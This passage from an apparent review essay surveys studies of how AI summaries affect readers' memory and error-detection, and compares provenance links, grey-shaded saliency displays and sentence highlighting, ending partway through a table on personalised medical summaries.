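A second experiment comes closer to ordinary reading because both versions were texts. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report on it. Errors in the report distorted people's memory and perception of the incident. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026),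 the researchers report that two of the safeguards they tried gave partial protection. One was having people actively review the report.

An earlier experiment found a much smaller effect. Its 180 participants read a news article, and some then read a summary or talked to a chatbot, either of which could be honest or misleading. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, people who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot had the strongest effect, and the people who talked to it were also the least confident in what they remembered.

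Sample size may explain part of the disagreement, since 180 people in five groups is only about 36 per group, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Timing may also matter. In the video study, the summary came a day or two after the event and just before the test, when Loftus, Miller and Burns found false information most damaging. People who refresh their memory with a summary before a meeting or an exam also read it well after the original and just before they need it, so the larger effect may be more relevant there.

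People can't rely on feeling sure of a memory. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) tested how AI-edited versions of images affect memory of the originals. Out of a possible 12 false memories, people who saw the unedited images again reported 2.3 on average, people who saw edited images reported 3.8, and people who saw AI-generated videos made from the edited images reported 4.6. The edited images also made people more confident in their false memories. The study used pictures rather than summaries, but a reader who checks a summary against memory also relies on feeling sure.

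None of these memory experiments covers the most common situation in web search, where people see the summary first and usually don't open the source. They have no memory of the source for the summary to distort, and nothing to compare the summary with. A person who reads that twin births are common after 35 simply learns that, and their only hint of an error is that the figure seems surprisingly high.

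## Does it help to put the source beside the summary and link the two?

The obvious way to help readers catch errors is to show the source on the same screen as the summary and add provenance links, which lead from a phrase in the summary to the source passage it is based on. A good link saves readers from searching for that passage.

### Four ways to point at the source

Links differ in how much text the reader must search after following them. The least precise links lead to a whole document, as the citations in Perplexity, SearchGPT and YouChat did when Worledge and colleagues tested cited answers in 2024. Few people click on such links, and those who do must find the right sentence themselves.

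A more precise design shows a quotation or short passage beside the claim. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked a model's answers about documents such as police reports and scientific papers. They found large amounts of evidence hard to interpret, even when it contained nothing unnecessary. When they had too little evidence or none, they often went back to searching for keywords. *eTracer* (2026) similarly criticizes links to whole passages because the reader has to scan a long text for the relevant sentence.

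The source notes in *TreeReader*, which appear on hover, are more precise still. The tool prompts the model to list two to five key points per paragraph and copy the original text that supports each one. Because the model writes out the copied text itself, it can contain errors. Claims about a whole section are also harder to check, because the side panel shows summaries of the section's parts instead of the original text.

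Five computer science researchers compared TreeReader with an ordinary PDF reader. With TreeReader, they found it easier on average to locate information and make sense of a section, but some struggled to retrieve specific details. The study excluded keyword search, which people normally use to find such details, and did not test whether anyone noticed when a summary was wrong.

The most precise design links each phrase. The table applies all four to the words "because of rust" in the abstractive bridge summary.

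| Design | What the reader gets | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the whole document | The full report, from the top | Find the sentence about rust |
| Cited quotation | The sentence "Engineers had found rust in two of the bridge's six supports in May", below the summary | Work out which part of the summary it supports |
| Source note on hover | The same sentence, perhaps with the one about costs, at the end of the summary sentence | Separate the evidence for the rust from the evidence for the costs |
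| Phrase link | The same sentence, highlighted in its place in the report | Decide whether it supports "because" |

With every design, the reader has to notice that the report mentions rust but never gives it as the council's reason. A precise link makes the comparison quicker, but it can also make the claim look confirmed, because the linked sentence does mention rust.

### How traceable text works

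Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, built phrase links for patients reading their medical records. The summary appears beside the doctor's note, and three prompts to GPT-4 produce the summary and its links:

1. The first prompt asks for a short summary that avoids jargon and keeps what matters to a non-expert.
2. The second splits the summary into claims, as small as possible, that together cover nearly all of it.
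3. The third matches each claim to a passage in the note.

The page marks each linked claim in light blue. Hovering over one turns the claim and its source passage a deeper blue. For example, "apart from an abnormal heart sound" is linked to "SEM at apex radiating to axilla", a doctor's shorthand for a heart murmur. The links also work in reverse, so a patient who doesn't understand the shorthand can point at it to see the plain wording. Holding down the Option key highlights every linked passage in the note.

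A reader may spot a hallucinated claim because it has no link, which suggests that nothing in the note supports it, or because it links to a related passage that contradicts it. According to one summary, the doctor had requested extra tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but the linked passage described the blood pressure as stable and asked for new values only for cholesterol.

The model adds these links after writing the summary, so they show where support can be found, not which words the model drew on. That is enough for checking a claim. Citations added afterwards can be poor, however, if the model wrote without the source. Worledge and colleagues found that when GPT-4 answered questions from memory and a program then looked for sources, the citations fully supported only 43% of sentences. In traceable text, the model has the note as input throughout, so its links should be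 better.

### The test on medical notes

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head recruited 21 people, mostly from a patient and family advisory council, and analysed the results of the 20 who finished. Their median age was 60. Each answered eight questions about other patients' notes, half with links and half without. Four questions were about summaries containing real GPT-4 hallucinations, and the other four were about summaries that doctors had checked. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the participant picked all the right ones and no others. A random guess would be correct about 3% of the time.

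| Summary | Correct with links | Correct without links |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a hallucination | 70% (28 of 40 answers) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Checked by doctors | 90% (36 of 40) | 75% (30 of 40) |

The difference for the checked summaries could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the difference for the hallucinated ones is very unlikely to be. Links also saved time. Questions about hallucinated summaries took 1.8 minutes on average with links and 2.9 without.

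The paper does not explicitly describe the screen without links, but the questions required participants to notice and resolve disagreements between the summary and the source, so they must have had both. If so, few participants without links overcame the summary's errors even with the source in view. They did much better when the summary was right than when it was wrong, which suggests that they mostly took their answers from the summary.

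The 12.5% doesn't measure how many readers would notice a hallucination in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the questions to be tricky, and a participant who spotted the error could still be marked wrong for missing another option. But participants also had a specific question to direct their attention, which people reading a summary at home usually don't have.

Participants felt about equally confident in their answers with links and without, so nothing prompted people without links to look harder, even though they got seven of every eight questions about hallucinated summaries wrong.

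In everyday use, the benefit also depends on how often summaries contain such errors. Medical residents who reviewed 34 of GPT-4's summaries found fabrications in three and extrapolations beyond the note in at most three others. When a summary is correct, the main benefit is probably speed.

At the end, participants read one of their own medical notes with the tool, and all 20 agreed that they would use it again. Six started from the summary and used the links to look up details, and three of these followed every link. Five who were more comfortable with medical notes started from the note and used the links to clarify it. Only two used the links in both directions, largely to check the summary. Most people seem to have used the links to find details or explain the note, which helps them understand it but reveals errors in the summary only by chance.

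### Links that mislead

Doctors checked 159 links from ten notes and judged 129 (81%) completely correct. Another 18 had "semantic issues", meaning that the claim differed slightly from the passage. One claim read "sore throat and cough" where the note had "rhinopharyngitis", an inflammation that often but not always causes both. The remaining 12 links were wrong, mostly because the summary contained a hallucinated claim that no passage supported, so links were least reliable for the claims readers most need to check.

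Experts can correct the links, but two doctors took 10 to 25 minutes to check and fix each pair of texts, typically a 150-word summary of a 300-word note. At their pay of $60 an hour, each summary cost $10 to $25, which might be affordable for a leaflet but hardly for every appointment.

Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make readers overestimate how well the source supports a summary. An experiment in *HoT* supports this concern, since highlighting arithmetic and reading answers tended to make wrong ones more convincing. The highlights linked each answer to facts in the question. An arithmetic answer can use every fact in the question and still add them up wrongly, so the highlights may have supported a part of the answer that was never in doubt.

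Showing readers evidence from the source itself has worked better. *PageGuide* (2026) presents a browser extension that marks the evidence for an answer on the web page. Among 92 users, it raised the share of wrong answers recognised as wrong from 60% to 70%, and the share of right answers recognised as right from 71% to 86%. It helped more with confirming right answers than with catching wrong ones.

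How evidence is presented can matter more than whether readers have it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about animal conservation, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the wording of the AI's answer, and the third had an explanation by a second AI.

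| What people could see | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

If 30% of the answers were wrong, the rate at which people caught them, shown in the last column, can be calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures in the two columns before it. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly in which mistakes they made. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly every right answer and most of the wrong ones.

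The explanations were biased because the prompt told the second AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. An AI asked to judge the answer honestly would probably mislead people less. The participants also weren't professionals with a stake in the data.

When an answer was a list or a synthesis, people who saw only passages tended to reject it too often, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain all the support. This matters for summaries. Accuracy on these answers was higher with the full article than with the passages, though the difference could be due to chance. Traceable text avoids this problem in principle, since its links lead into the full source.

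*eTracer* proposes that each link should show contradicting sentences as well as supporting ones. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues built such a display for answers that cite scientific papers (*Attribution Gradients*, 2025). Clicking a sentence splits it into claims, and clicking a claim shows how many excerpts support or contradict it. The reader can open an excerpt in its paper, next to an explanation. If the excerpt cites another paper, the reader can also see what that paper reported.

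Fifteen postgraduate and medical students spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with this display, and ten minutes on another claim with a chatbot that answers questions about papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who did not know which tool they had used scored the rewrites for faithfulness to the evidence, and the average was 4.0 after the display and 2.9 after the chatbot. The study used two claims and one grader, but it suggests that readers understand a claim better when the contradicting excerpts are laid out for them.

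### New wording slows the check

The further a summary's wording departs from the source, the longer it takes to check. Worledge and colleagues had 31 people rate answers to 480 questions, produced in seven ways ranging from plain excerpts to free abstraction. They timed how long each person needed to decide whether the citations supported everything in a sentence. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than sentences made of quotations, and the most abstractive took up to three times as long.

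Ratings of usefulness rose by as much as 200% from the plain excerpts to the most abstractive answers. People rated usefulness on a scale from 1 to 3, where a 200% rise would mean going from the lowest possible score to the highest, so the percentage probably comes from rescaled scores. The size of the increase is therefore less clear than its direction.

Abstractive sentences took longer to check than quotations even when their citations fully supported them, so mistakes do not explain the extra time. The number of citations explains at most part of it. Sentences by GPT-4 with sources added afterwards had about three citations each, compared with 1.2 for quoted sentences, but cited sentences from Google's Gemini had only one each and still took longer to check than quotations.

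Quotations had an advantage partly because the instructions told the people checking them that every quotation matched its source word for word, so they only had to consider whether it was out of context. Users of today's assistants can't assume this, since assistants sometimes misquote. A simple program can restore the guarantee by searching the source for the exact words.

New wording also makes faults harder to see. When a sentence made of quotations lacked full support, 68% of the time it had no citation, which readers can see at a glance. When a sentence in an entailed answer (one that may drop details but should add nothing) lacked full support, 67% of the time it had a citation that supported only part of it, which readers can discover only by opening the citation.

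The times above are for single sentences. Abstractive answers are shorter overall, with entailed answers averaging 33 words and quoted answers 57, but whole entailed answers still took about as long to check as quoted ones, or longer. These were all answers to questions, and the study did not test whether citations help people catch hallucinations.

### When checking beats reading

A reader who has to check every claim in a summary might do better to read the source. Suppose someone reads four words a second and needs 20 seconds to follow a link and judge the claim. Each check then takes as long as reading 80 words. Reading and checking a summary of *S* words and *n* claims takes as long as reading *S* + 80*n* words, so it saves time only if the source is longer than that.

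For a 200-word summary with 12 claims, the break-even length is 1,160 words, so checking the summary is much faster than reading a 3,000-word article. For a 150-word summary with eight claims, it is 790 words, so a 300-word medical note is quicker to read in full. The table also includes two slower checking times, because 20 seconds per check is optimistic. People needed 33 seconds with the passages in the study by Irons and colleagues, and 67 seconds per task with *PageGuide*.

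| | 3,000-word article, 12 claims | 300-word note, 8 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole source | 12 min 30 s | 1 min 15 s |
| Read the summary and check every claim, 20 s each | 4 min 50 s | 3 min 18 s |
| The same, 33 s each | 7 min 26 s | 5 min 2 s |
| The same, 67 s each | 14 min 14 s | 9 min 34 s |

Checking saves time if each check takes less than about 58 seconds for the article, or less than five seconds for the note.

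This seems to contradict the traceable text study, in which links saved time on notes of about this length. But the participants answered one question at a time and could go straight to one or two links, whereas the table is for a reader who checks everything. The notes were also full of medical shorthand, which a patient can't read at 240 words a minute, so links save more time there than the table indicates.

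Many readers will check only a few claims. If one of 12 claims is wrong and a reader checks three at random, there is a 25% chance that the wrong claim is among them. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw passages caught about 81% of wrong answers. At that rate, the reader would catch the error about 20% of the time. When time is short, checking the claims that would change a decision is more useful than checking the first three.

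### Why a perfect check still misses omissions

A provenance link starts from something in the summary. The bridge summary doesn't mention the limit of thirty people, so no link leads to it. A teacher could follow every link, find every claim except the cause of the closure fully supported, and still bring a class of forty. The 4 minutes 50 seconds in the table covers only a check of 12 claims, while the 12 minutes 30 seconds spent reading the source also covers everything the summary left out.

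The Option key in traceable text helps readers find what a summary omitted. It highlights the source passages that have a link, so the unhighlighted text is roughly what was left out. In a 300-word note, a patient can read that text in under a minute. But if 12 claims in a summary of a 3,000-word article each link to a 25-word sentence, the links cover 300 words and leave 2,700, which take more than 11 minutes to read. Checking the claims as well brings the total to about 16 minutes, longer than reading the whole article.

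A program could list the omissions instead. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the claims from scientific papers in advance and matches them with the claims in an AI's answer. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text using both this tool and an ordinary display with source citations.

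The researchers trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they relied on its text just as much, judging by how little they changed it. Readers can know that a text has gaps and still lack the time or energy to fill them. These researchers were short of time, and although they appreciated the breakdown of claims, they found that it cluttered the screen.

Long lists of omissions would make this worse. The bridge paragraph contains at least 12 facts in 84 words. A 3,000-word article with a quarter of that density would contain over 100 facts, and a summary with 12 claims would leave out about 90 of them. Most of those omissions would be justified, but the reader would have to pick out the few that matter.

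The source can also stay in the main column, with AI-generated text as notes beside it. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, tested this layout with documents of about 500 words. Participants preferred AI notes attached to particular passages over a separate chat panel, and preferred choosing the passages themselves over letting the AI choose. A further experiment compared six kinds of note, ranging from notes the AI wrote to notes that required more work from the reader. The degree of AI involvement made no measurable difference to scores on a comprehension test two hours later. This layout keeps the full source in view, but the reader still has the whole document to read.

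## Can the full text itself be made quicker to read?

Gu and colleagues wanted to make documents quicker to read. Their display shows every word in its original order but prints the less important words in lighter grey. They call the technique grammar-preserving text saliency modulation. Saliency is how strongly a word stands out, and "grammar-preserving" means that the darker words still form complete sentences by themselves. Someone in a hurry can therefore read only the darker words and turn to the grey ones when a detail matters.

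### Deleting words in rounds

The program finds the less important words by sentence compression, which it applies to each paragraph several times. A single sentence offers little to cut, and choices about a whole document would be so large that readers might often disagree with them, so Gu and colleagues settled on the paragraph. Each round has four steps:

1. The program sends the paragraph to GPT-4 eight times with the same prompt, which asks the model to delete words or phrases "that don't contribute much to its meaning, but keep readability". The prompt also forbids adding or changing words.
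2. GPT-4 sometimes adds or changes words anyway. The program compares each reply with the paragraph, removes any additions and restores the original words.
3. The program gives each of the eight candidates four scores between 0 and 1 and averages them.
4. The candidate with the highest average goes into the next round.

The rounds stop when none of the eight candidates deletes anything. Words deleted in the first round appear in the lightest grey, words deleted later in darker greys, and words that are never deleted in black. Gu and colleagues followed web accessibility guidelines on contrast, so even the lightest words should be legible.

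The four scores measure different things:

- **Fidelity** is the similarity between the candidate and the original paragraph. The program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the two lists.
- **Length** is how close the candidate comes to 85% of the length of the previous round's text.
- **Paraphrase** is higher the fewer words GPT-4 added or changed before the program undid its changes.
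- **Grammar** is GPT-4's own grade for the repaired text: 1 for correct, 0.5 for moderately grammatical and 0 for bad.

The first sentence of the bridge paragraph might go through three rounds like this (an invented example):

| Round | Words deleted | Text that remains | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane footbridge to cyclists until October. | 16 words |
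| 1 | on Tuesday | The town council voted to close the Mill Lane footbridge to cyclists until October. | 14 (88% of 16) |
| 2 | Mill Lane | The town council voted to close the footbridge to cyclists until October. | 12 (86% of 14) |
| 3 | until October | The town council voted to close the footbridge to cyclists. | 10 (83% of 12) |

The reader would see the sentence once, with "on Tuesday" in the lightest grey, "Mill Lane" a little darker, "until October" darker still and the other ten words in black. The 85% target applies to the whole paragraph, so one sentence may lose more or fewer words in a round.

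Suppose a fourth round produces two candidates. One deletes "town" and leaves nine words. The other deletes "to cyclists" and leaves eight, so the council now seems to have closed the bridge to everyone. Three of the four scores are the same for both candidates, because both are grammatical, neither adds a word, and both are half a word from the 8.5-word target. Only the fidelity score could differ, and it measures how similar two texts are, not whether one entails the other.

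Fidelity also counts for only a quarter of the average. Suppose one candidate loses an important condition and scores 0.90 for fidelity and 1 for everything else, which gives an average of 0.975. Another keeps the condition but has awkward grammar, and scores 0.98 for fidelity, 0.5 for grammar and 1 for the rest, which gives an average of 0.87. The program would choose the first. Gu and colleagues accept that the program will sometimes make bad choices, but they argue that a condition in grey is still on the page, whereas a summary would have dropped it.

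Keeping every word also limits how much time the display can save. If each round meets the 85% target exactly, four rounds leave about 52% of the text in black. At four words a second, the black words of a 3,000-word article would take about six and a half minutes to read, compared with 12 and a half minutes for the whole article and 50 seconds for a 200-word summary.

### Two tests with exam passages

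Gu and colleagues tested the display on passages from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Each passage had about 450 words and four questions. Participants had up to ten minutes per passage and were told to work as fast as they could. The two studies had 18 participants each, and nobody took part in both. Every participant read one passage in each of three displays.

The greying in the first study was only partly automatic. A person picked the best of GPT-4's candidates, undid any rewording and corrected the grammar, so the study tested whether greying helps when it is done well. The second study used the fully automatic program.

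| Study | Display | Average time | Score compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Plain text | 9.3 minutes | – |
| First | Greyed text | 7.9 minutes | About half a question higher (could be chance) |
| First | Greyed text with a slider that hides the lighter words | Not significantly faster than plain text | About three quarters of a question higher |
| Second | Plain text | 9.25 minutes | – |
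| Second | Greyed text | 8.1 minutes | Significantly higher |
| Second | Text greyed by word frequency | 9.5 minutes | Significantly lower |

Greying cut the time taken by about 15% in the first study and 12% in the second, and neither saving is likely to be due to chance. Participants in the second study also found the task less mentally demanding with greyed text (3.98 on a seven-point scale, against 5.13 with plain text).

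The ten-minute limit makes these figures harder to interpret. People reading plain text took more than nine minutes on average, so many must have been close to the limit. Some would probably have taken longer without it, so the true time saving may be larger. But some may also have scored lower because they ran out of time, and the gain in scores might shrink if people could read at their own pace.

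The slider in the first study let readers hide all text below a chosen shade. It was the only display in that study with significantly higher scores than plain text, but Gu and colleagues left it out of the final version. Readers were not significantly faster with it, perhaps because some spent time playing with the controls, and they did not score significantly differently with the simpler display. Hiding text also undermined the purpose of the design, because readers can't notice that a word was wrongly shaded if they can't see it. The study did not measure how often the hidden text contained something a reader needed. One participant in the second study, who never saw the slider, still wished they could "put away" the grey words.

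The second study also compared the display with a version in which the darker words did not have to form grammatical text. Participants saw one passage in both versions side by side. Fifteen of the 18 noticed a difference, and all 15 preferred the grammatical version. One complained that the other version greyed words such as "the", "a" and "to", which hold a sentence together. Gu and colleagues conclude that grammar is key to the gain in efficiency, but this comparison measured only preferences, not speed or comprehension.

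All but one of the 36 participants were under 35, and all were fluent in English. The studies don't show how well greying works for older people, dyslexic readers or people with poor sight, for whom pale text may be harder to read. Even in this group, one person struggled with the lightest grey.

### Where readers' eyes go

The eye-tracking study that followed, *Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?* (2024), recorded where 24 college students looked as they read GRE passages one paragraph at a time, some greyed and some plain. Some or all of the data from three students was lost because of recording problems and skipped paragraphs.

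The table groups words by their shade in the greyed version. The plain-text columns show how people treated the same words when they were printed in black, with nothing marking them as unimportant.

| Shade in the greyed version | Chance of skipping a word, greyed | Chance of skipping it, plain | Time per word, greyed | Time per word, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25% | 30% | 304 ms | 291 ms |
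| Darkest grey | 25% | 21% | 270 ms | 302 ms |
| Middle grey | 45% | 35% | 195 ms | 277 ms |
| Light grey | 39% | 29% | 193 ms | 296 ms |
| Lightest grey | 44% | 28% | 184 ms | 289 ms |

Greying cut the time readers spent on the lightest words by about a third, from 289 to 184 milliseconds, and increased the time they spent on the black words by only 4%. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from looking less at the grey words.

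Readers treated black and the darkest grey much alike, and the three lighter shades much alike, so the figures look more like a step than the gradual change the study describes. This fits the first two studies, in which some people had trouble telling the shades apart. If most readers see only "dark" and "light", the exact order in which the program deletes words matters less than whether a word appears dark or light.

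Despite the study's title, the students did not clearly perform better with greyed text. They answered 0.71 of two questions correctly on average, compared with 0.62 for plain text, and the difference could easily be due to chance, though they found the greyed text less demanding.

Readers sometimes ignored the shading. They tended to stop at grey words such as "however" and "therefore", and at the beginning and end of a paragraph even when those were grey. They also looked at a few words in any long grey stretch, possibly because skipping so much made them uneasy. These habits would protect a reader from some bad shading choices, such as greying a "however" that introduces an exception.

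They would give less protection in the bridge paragraph. The limit on pedestrians, "provided that no more than thirty cross at once", is in the middle of the paragraph, contains none of those signal words, and is short enough to jump over. Readers looked at more than half of even the lightest words, but many jumped straight from one dark passage to the next, so they could skip a whole grey clause.

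### Highlighting whole sentences

Highlighting the important sentences is an older way to guide a reader through a full text. It leaves every word in black and marks whole sentences, so a highlight on the engineers' judgement would include the limit of thirty people, whereas greying could leave the judgement in black and put the limit in grey. Like an extractive summary, highlighting can still separate a claim from a condition in the next sentence, but that sentence remains on the page.

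*HiText* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that highlights the five top-ranked sentences of an article. When the reader points at a paragraph, the tool also highlights other sentences there, in paler colours according to their rank. It ranks each sentence by its similarity to all the others, on the theory that sentences close to the main message matter most. Half the sentences get a score of zero. A sentence that states an exception is often unlike its neighbours, so this method could easily rank it near the bottom.

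Ten people took 263 seconds on average to read a plain text and answer a question about it, 199 seconds with the top five sentences highlighted and 110 seconds with the paler highlights as well. When another ten people had only two minutes, four answered correctly with plain text, seven with the top five highlighted and all ten with the full system. But each display always came with its own text and its own single question, so an easier question could explain part or all of the gain. The texts also differed in length. The plain one had 649 words, and the other two had 974 and 818. The timing test counted only people who got every answer right.

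Fok, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2022) ran a better-controlled test of Scim, which highlights sentences in scientific papers in four colours, one each for the objective, novelty, method and results. Readers can increase or reduce the number of highlights in the whole paper or in one paragraph.

In the test, 19 people looked for the answers to multiple-choice questions about research papers. When the answer was in a sentence Scim had highlighted, they found it in 94 seconds on average, compared with 127 in an ordinary document reader. When the answer was elsewhere, they took 95 seconds with Scim and 108 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Fok and colleagues had worried that highlights would slow people down when the answer was elsewhere, but found no sign of this.

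That is reassuring for people who know what they are looking for. The participants had a question to answer and could keep trying until they got it right, and some searched the paper for keywords. Someone skimming a paper to find out what it contains has no such question, and nothing prompts them to look outside the highlights.

Twelve students also used Scim for two weeks and kept a diary. In 74 of 105 entries they reported that the highlights had helped. The tool was most useful for dense passages and for papers outside the reader's own field. But several students found that highlighted sentences made little sense without their context, which was sometimes in another section, so they had to jump back and forth. Extractive summaries have the same problem when "they" or "that" has nothing to refer to, although Scim's readers could still find the missing context in the paper. One student who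 was not very interested in a paper used the highlights as a summary instead of looking at it closely.

Early testers of Scim were uncomfortable with long passages that had no highlights. Fok and colleagues therefore spread the highlights so that most paragraphs have at least one. This makes a highlight harder to interpret, since it may mark an important sentence or just the best one in an unimportant paragraph.

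Fok and colleagues also tried greying the less important text, but dropped the idea because it distracted readers and made the grey text harder to read. Most of Gu and colleagues' participants had the opposite reaction. Gu's participants had to read short exam passages closely enough to answer questions, while Scim's testers were skimming whole research papers. Either the length of the text or the kind of reading could explain the disagreement, but no study has compared the two displays directly.

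### When the emphasis is wrong

Gu and colleagues call their display AI-resilient, meaning that readers can notice the machine's wrong choices, judge them and recover. A mistake that would cause an omission or misrepresentation in a summary would appear here as a word in the wrong shade, next to all the text the reader needs to judge it. As evidence, they cite a participant who complained that the program sometimes greyed transition words, which hid the logic between sentences.

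The complaint shows that a reader can notice a questionable shade, but not that readers usually do or that they recover. Neither study of 18 people included deliberate errors, for example by asking a question whose answer depended on a wrongly greyed condition, and in the first study a person had checked the greying beforehand. The better scores show that greying helps when the program's choices are mostly good.

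The word-frequency display is the closest these studies came to testing bad emphasis. It printed common words in lighter grey and rare words in darker grey, an idea from earlier skimming tools. It greyed about as many words as Gu and colleagues' own display, so the two differed mainly in which words were grey. People scored significantly worse with the word-frequency display than with plain text.

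Those readers noticed that the grey words were badly chosen. Asked whether the choice made sense, they gave an average rating of 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the grammar-preserving display. They still did worse than with unmarked text, even though every word was on the page, so noticing badly chosen greying is not enough to undo its effect. The scattered greying may have made the text tiring to read without leading anyone to a false conclusion.

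In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) deliberately gave some readers bad highlights. They paid 1,337 online workers to sort texts, for example by deciding whether a research abstract described a study of older people or whether an Amazon review was about a book. One group saw plain text. The others saw the full text with parts highlighted, and the researchers told them only that the highlights might help. Depending on the group, the highlights were useful in none, a third, two thirds or all of the texts.

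Useful highlights saved time in two of the three sorting tasks but did not make people significantly more accurate in any of them. In a harder version of one task, with six long abstracts on each page, the median time per abstract fell from 23 seconds to 13 when 83% of the texts had useful highlights.

Bad highlights did more damage when they were mixed with good ones. In the book-review task, workers who had useful highlights in only a third of the texts were significantly less accurate than every other group, including the group with plain text. This was the only significant loss against plain text in the main experiment, although accuracy tended to rise with the quality of the highlights. Ramírez and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez, which found that inappropriate highlighting harmed both comprehension and readers' judgement of how well they had understood.

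The speed of the workers whose highlights were never useful is harder to explain. They took a median of 18.5 seconds to decide whether an abstract was about technology for social contact, compared with 32.5 for workers with plain text. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that these workers learned to ignore the highlights, but then they should have been about as slow as the plain-text group. They were also significantly less accurate than workers whose highlights were always useful, so some may have relied on the highlights and quickly chosen a wrong answer.

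A mostly reliable tool may therefore be riskier in one respect than an obviously bad one, because readers have good reason to trust its next highlight. The sorting experiment doesn't settle this, because the greatest harm came when two thirds of the texts had useless highlights, and a current model would presumably do much better. The three summarisation and question-answering programs that Ramírez and colleagues tried in 2019 produced useful highlights in only 18 to 62% of texts.

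There seems to be no newer experiment that deliberately misplaces highlights and uses current models for comparison. *HoT* and *PageGuide* tested whether highlights help people judge a model's answers, but the errors were in the answers, not in the choice of what to highlight.

It is also unclear how often current models would emphasise the wrong words. In a test by Nakayashiki and Watanabe, the top fifth of sentences as ranked by GPT-5.4 left out about 62% of the sentences readers had marked most often. A display that emphasised only that top fifth would make the omitted sentences look unimportant.

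That figure isn't an error rate, because popular sentences aren't always important. Readers also want different things from a page, so any one pattern of emphasis will suit some of them badly.

### When a small word matters

Lawyers are a hard test for greying because a short word can decide a case. Swoopes and colleagues demonstrated Gu and colleagues' display to the 22 legal professionals they interviewed. The examples were research papers, not contracts. After the first session, participants watched the tool instead of using it, so their answers are first impressions.

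Nine of them worried about missing something important in grey, especially small modifiers. One mentioned "at least" and "at minimum". The grammar score would not stop the program from greying "at least" in "The tenant must give at least 30 days' notice", because the sentence is still grammatical without it. Another mentioned "must" and "may". Greying could make "may" easy to overlook, though it would not replace one word with the other.

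One lawyer called the display "totally useless" because lawyers have to read every word. Another hoped it would spare them the first reading. If shading guides lawyers' eyes as it did the students', a lawyer who skips the first reading has no reason to look at an exception shown in grey.

Even so, ten of the participants who compared the display with AI-written summaries preferred the display, and four preferred the summaries. Those who liked the display valued having the rest of the text within reach. One said of AI summaries, "I don't know what got left out". Greyed text stays on the page, so readers can check what they skipped, although they still have to look.

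The four who preferred summaries had different reasons. One wanted an interpretation, not the same text with parts greyed. Another could not ignore the grey words and kept trying to read everything, which made reading harder. Greying saves time only for people who can skip the grey text, and they might miss an exception in it.

The risk depends on when they use the display. One lawyer would not use it for a first reading of anything, but would use it after a full reading to refresh their memory. By then they would already have read any exception the program had greyed.

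## What if the reader cannot fall back on the full text?

The full text protects people from a summary's errors only if they are able to read it. A lawyer who distrusts a machine's choice to grey out words in a contract can go back and read them. But a patient may not understand a medical paper even in full, and few researchers have time to read every abstract from a large conference. A defendant depends on a judge's reading of the case file, and may never learn that the judge started from a summary. These people differ in whether they can notice, judge and recover from a machine's choices, and in what could replace the full text for them.

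### When the text is too hard

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two substitutes for the medical reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on treatments. One was the plain-language summary that a review's authors or editors had written. The other was a summary that GPT-5.2 wrote for one particular reader.

Fifty people in the US with no medical training each read three of the expert-written summaries. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and GPT-5.2 then summarised each review's abstract to suit their questions. They averaged 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension questions with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries, 13 did worse and 10 scored the same.

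This doesn't show that AI writes better summaries than experts. The personalised summaries were over 100 words shorter on average, and people may have learned something from the chat before reading them. Everyone also read the expert-written summaries first, so practice could have helped, although scores did not rise steadily within either half. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones but rated the two about equally. So the chance to ask questions may matter more than who writes the summary.

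The participants were probably not the readers who struggle most. Only 50 of the 128 eligible people finished every stage, and all 50 correctly answered a test question about reducing a health risk.

A separate test of five models partly answers the question in the paper's full title, "at What Cost?" Each model summarised abstracts with and without information about the reader, such as survey answers on education and health. The table shows results for two of the models. "Restated claims" come from the abstract. "Added explanations" are background information supplied by the model, which GPT-5.2 checked against five passages from medical papers. Full support scored 1 and partial support 0.5.

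| Model | Information about the reader | Support for restated claims | Support for added explanations | Summaries that reinforced a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 0.976 | 0.642 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Survey answers | 0.952 | 0.509 | 0% |
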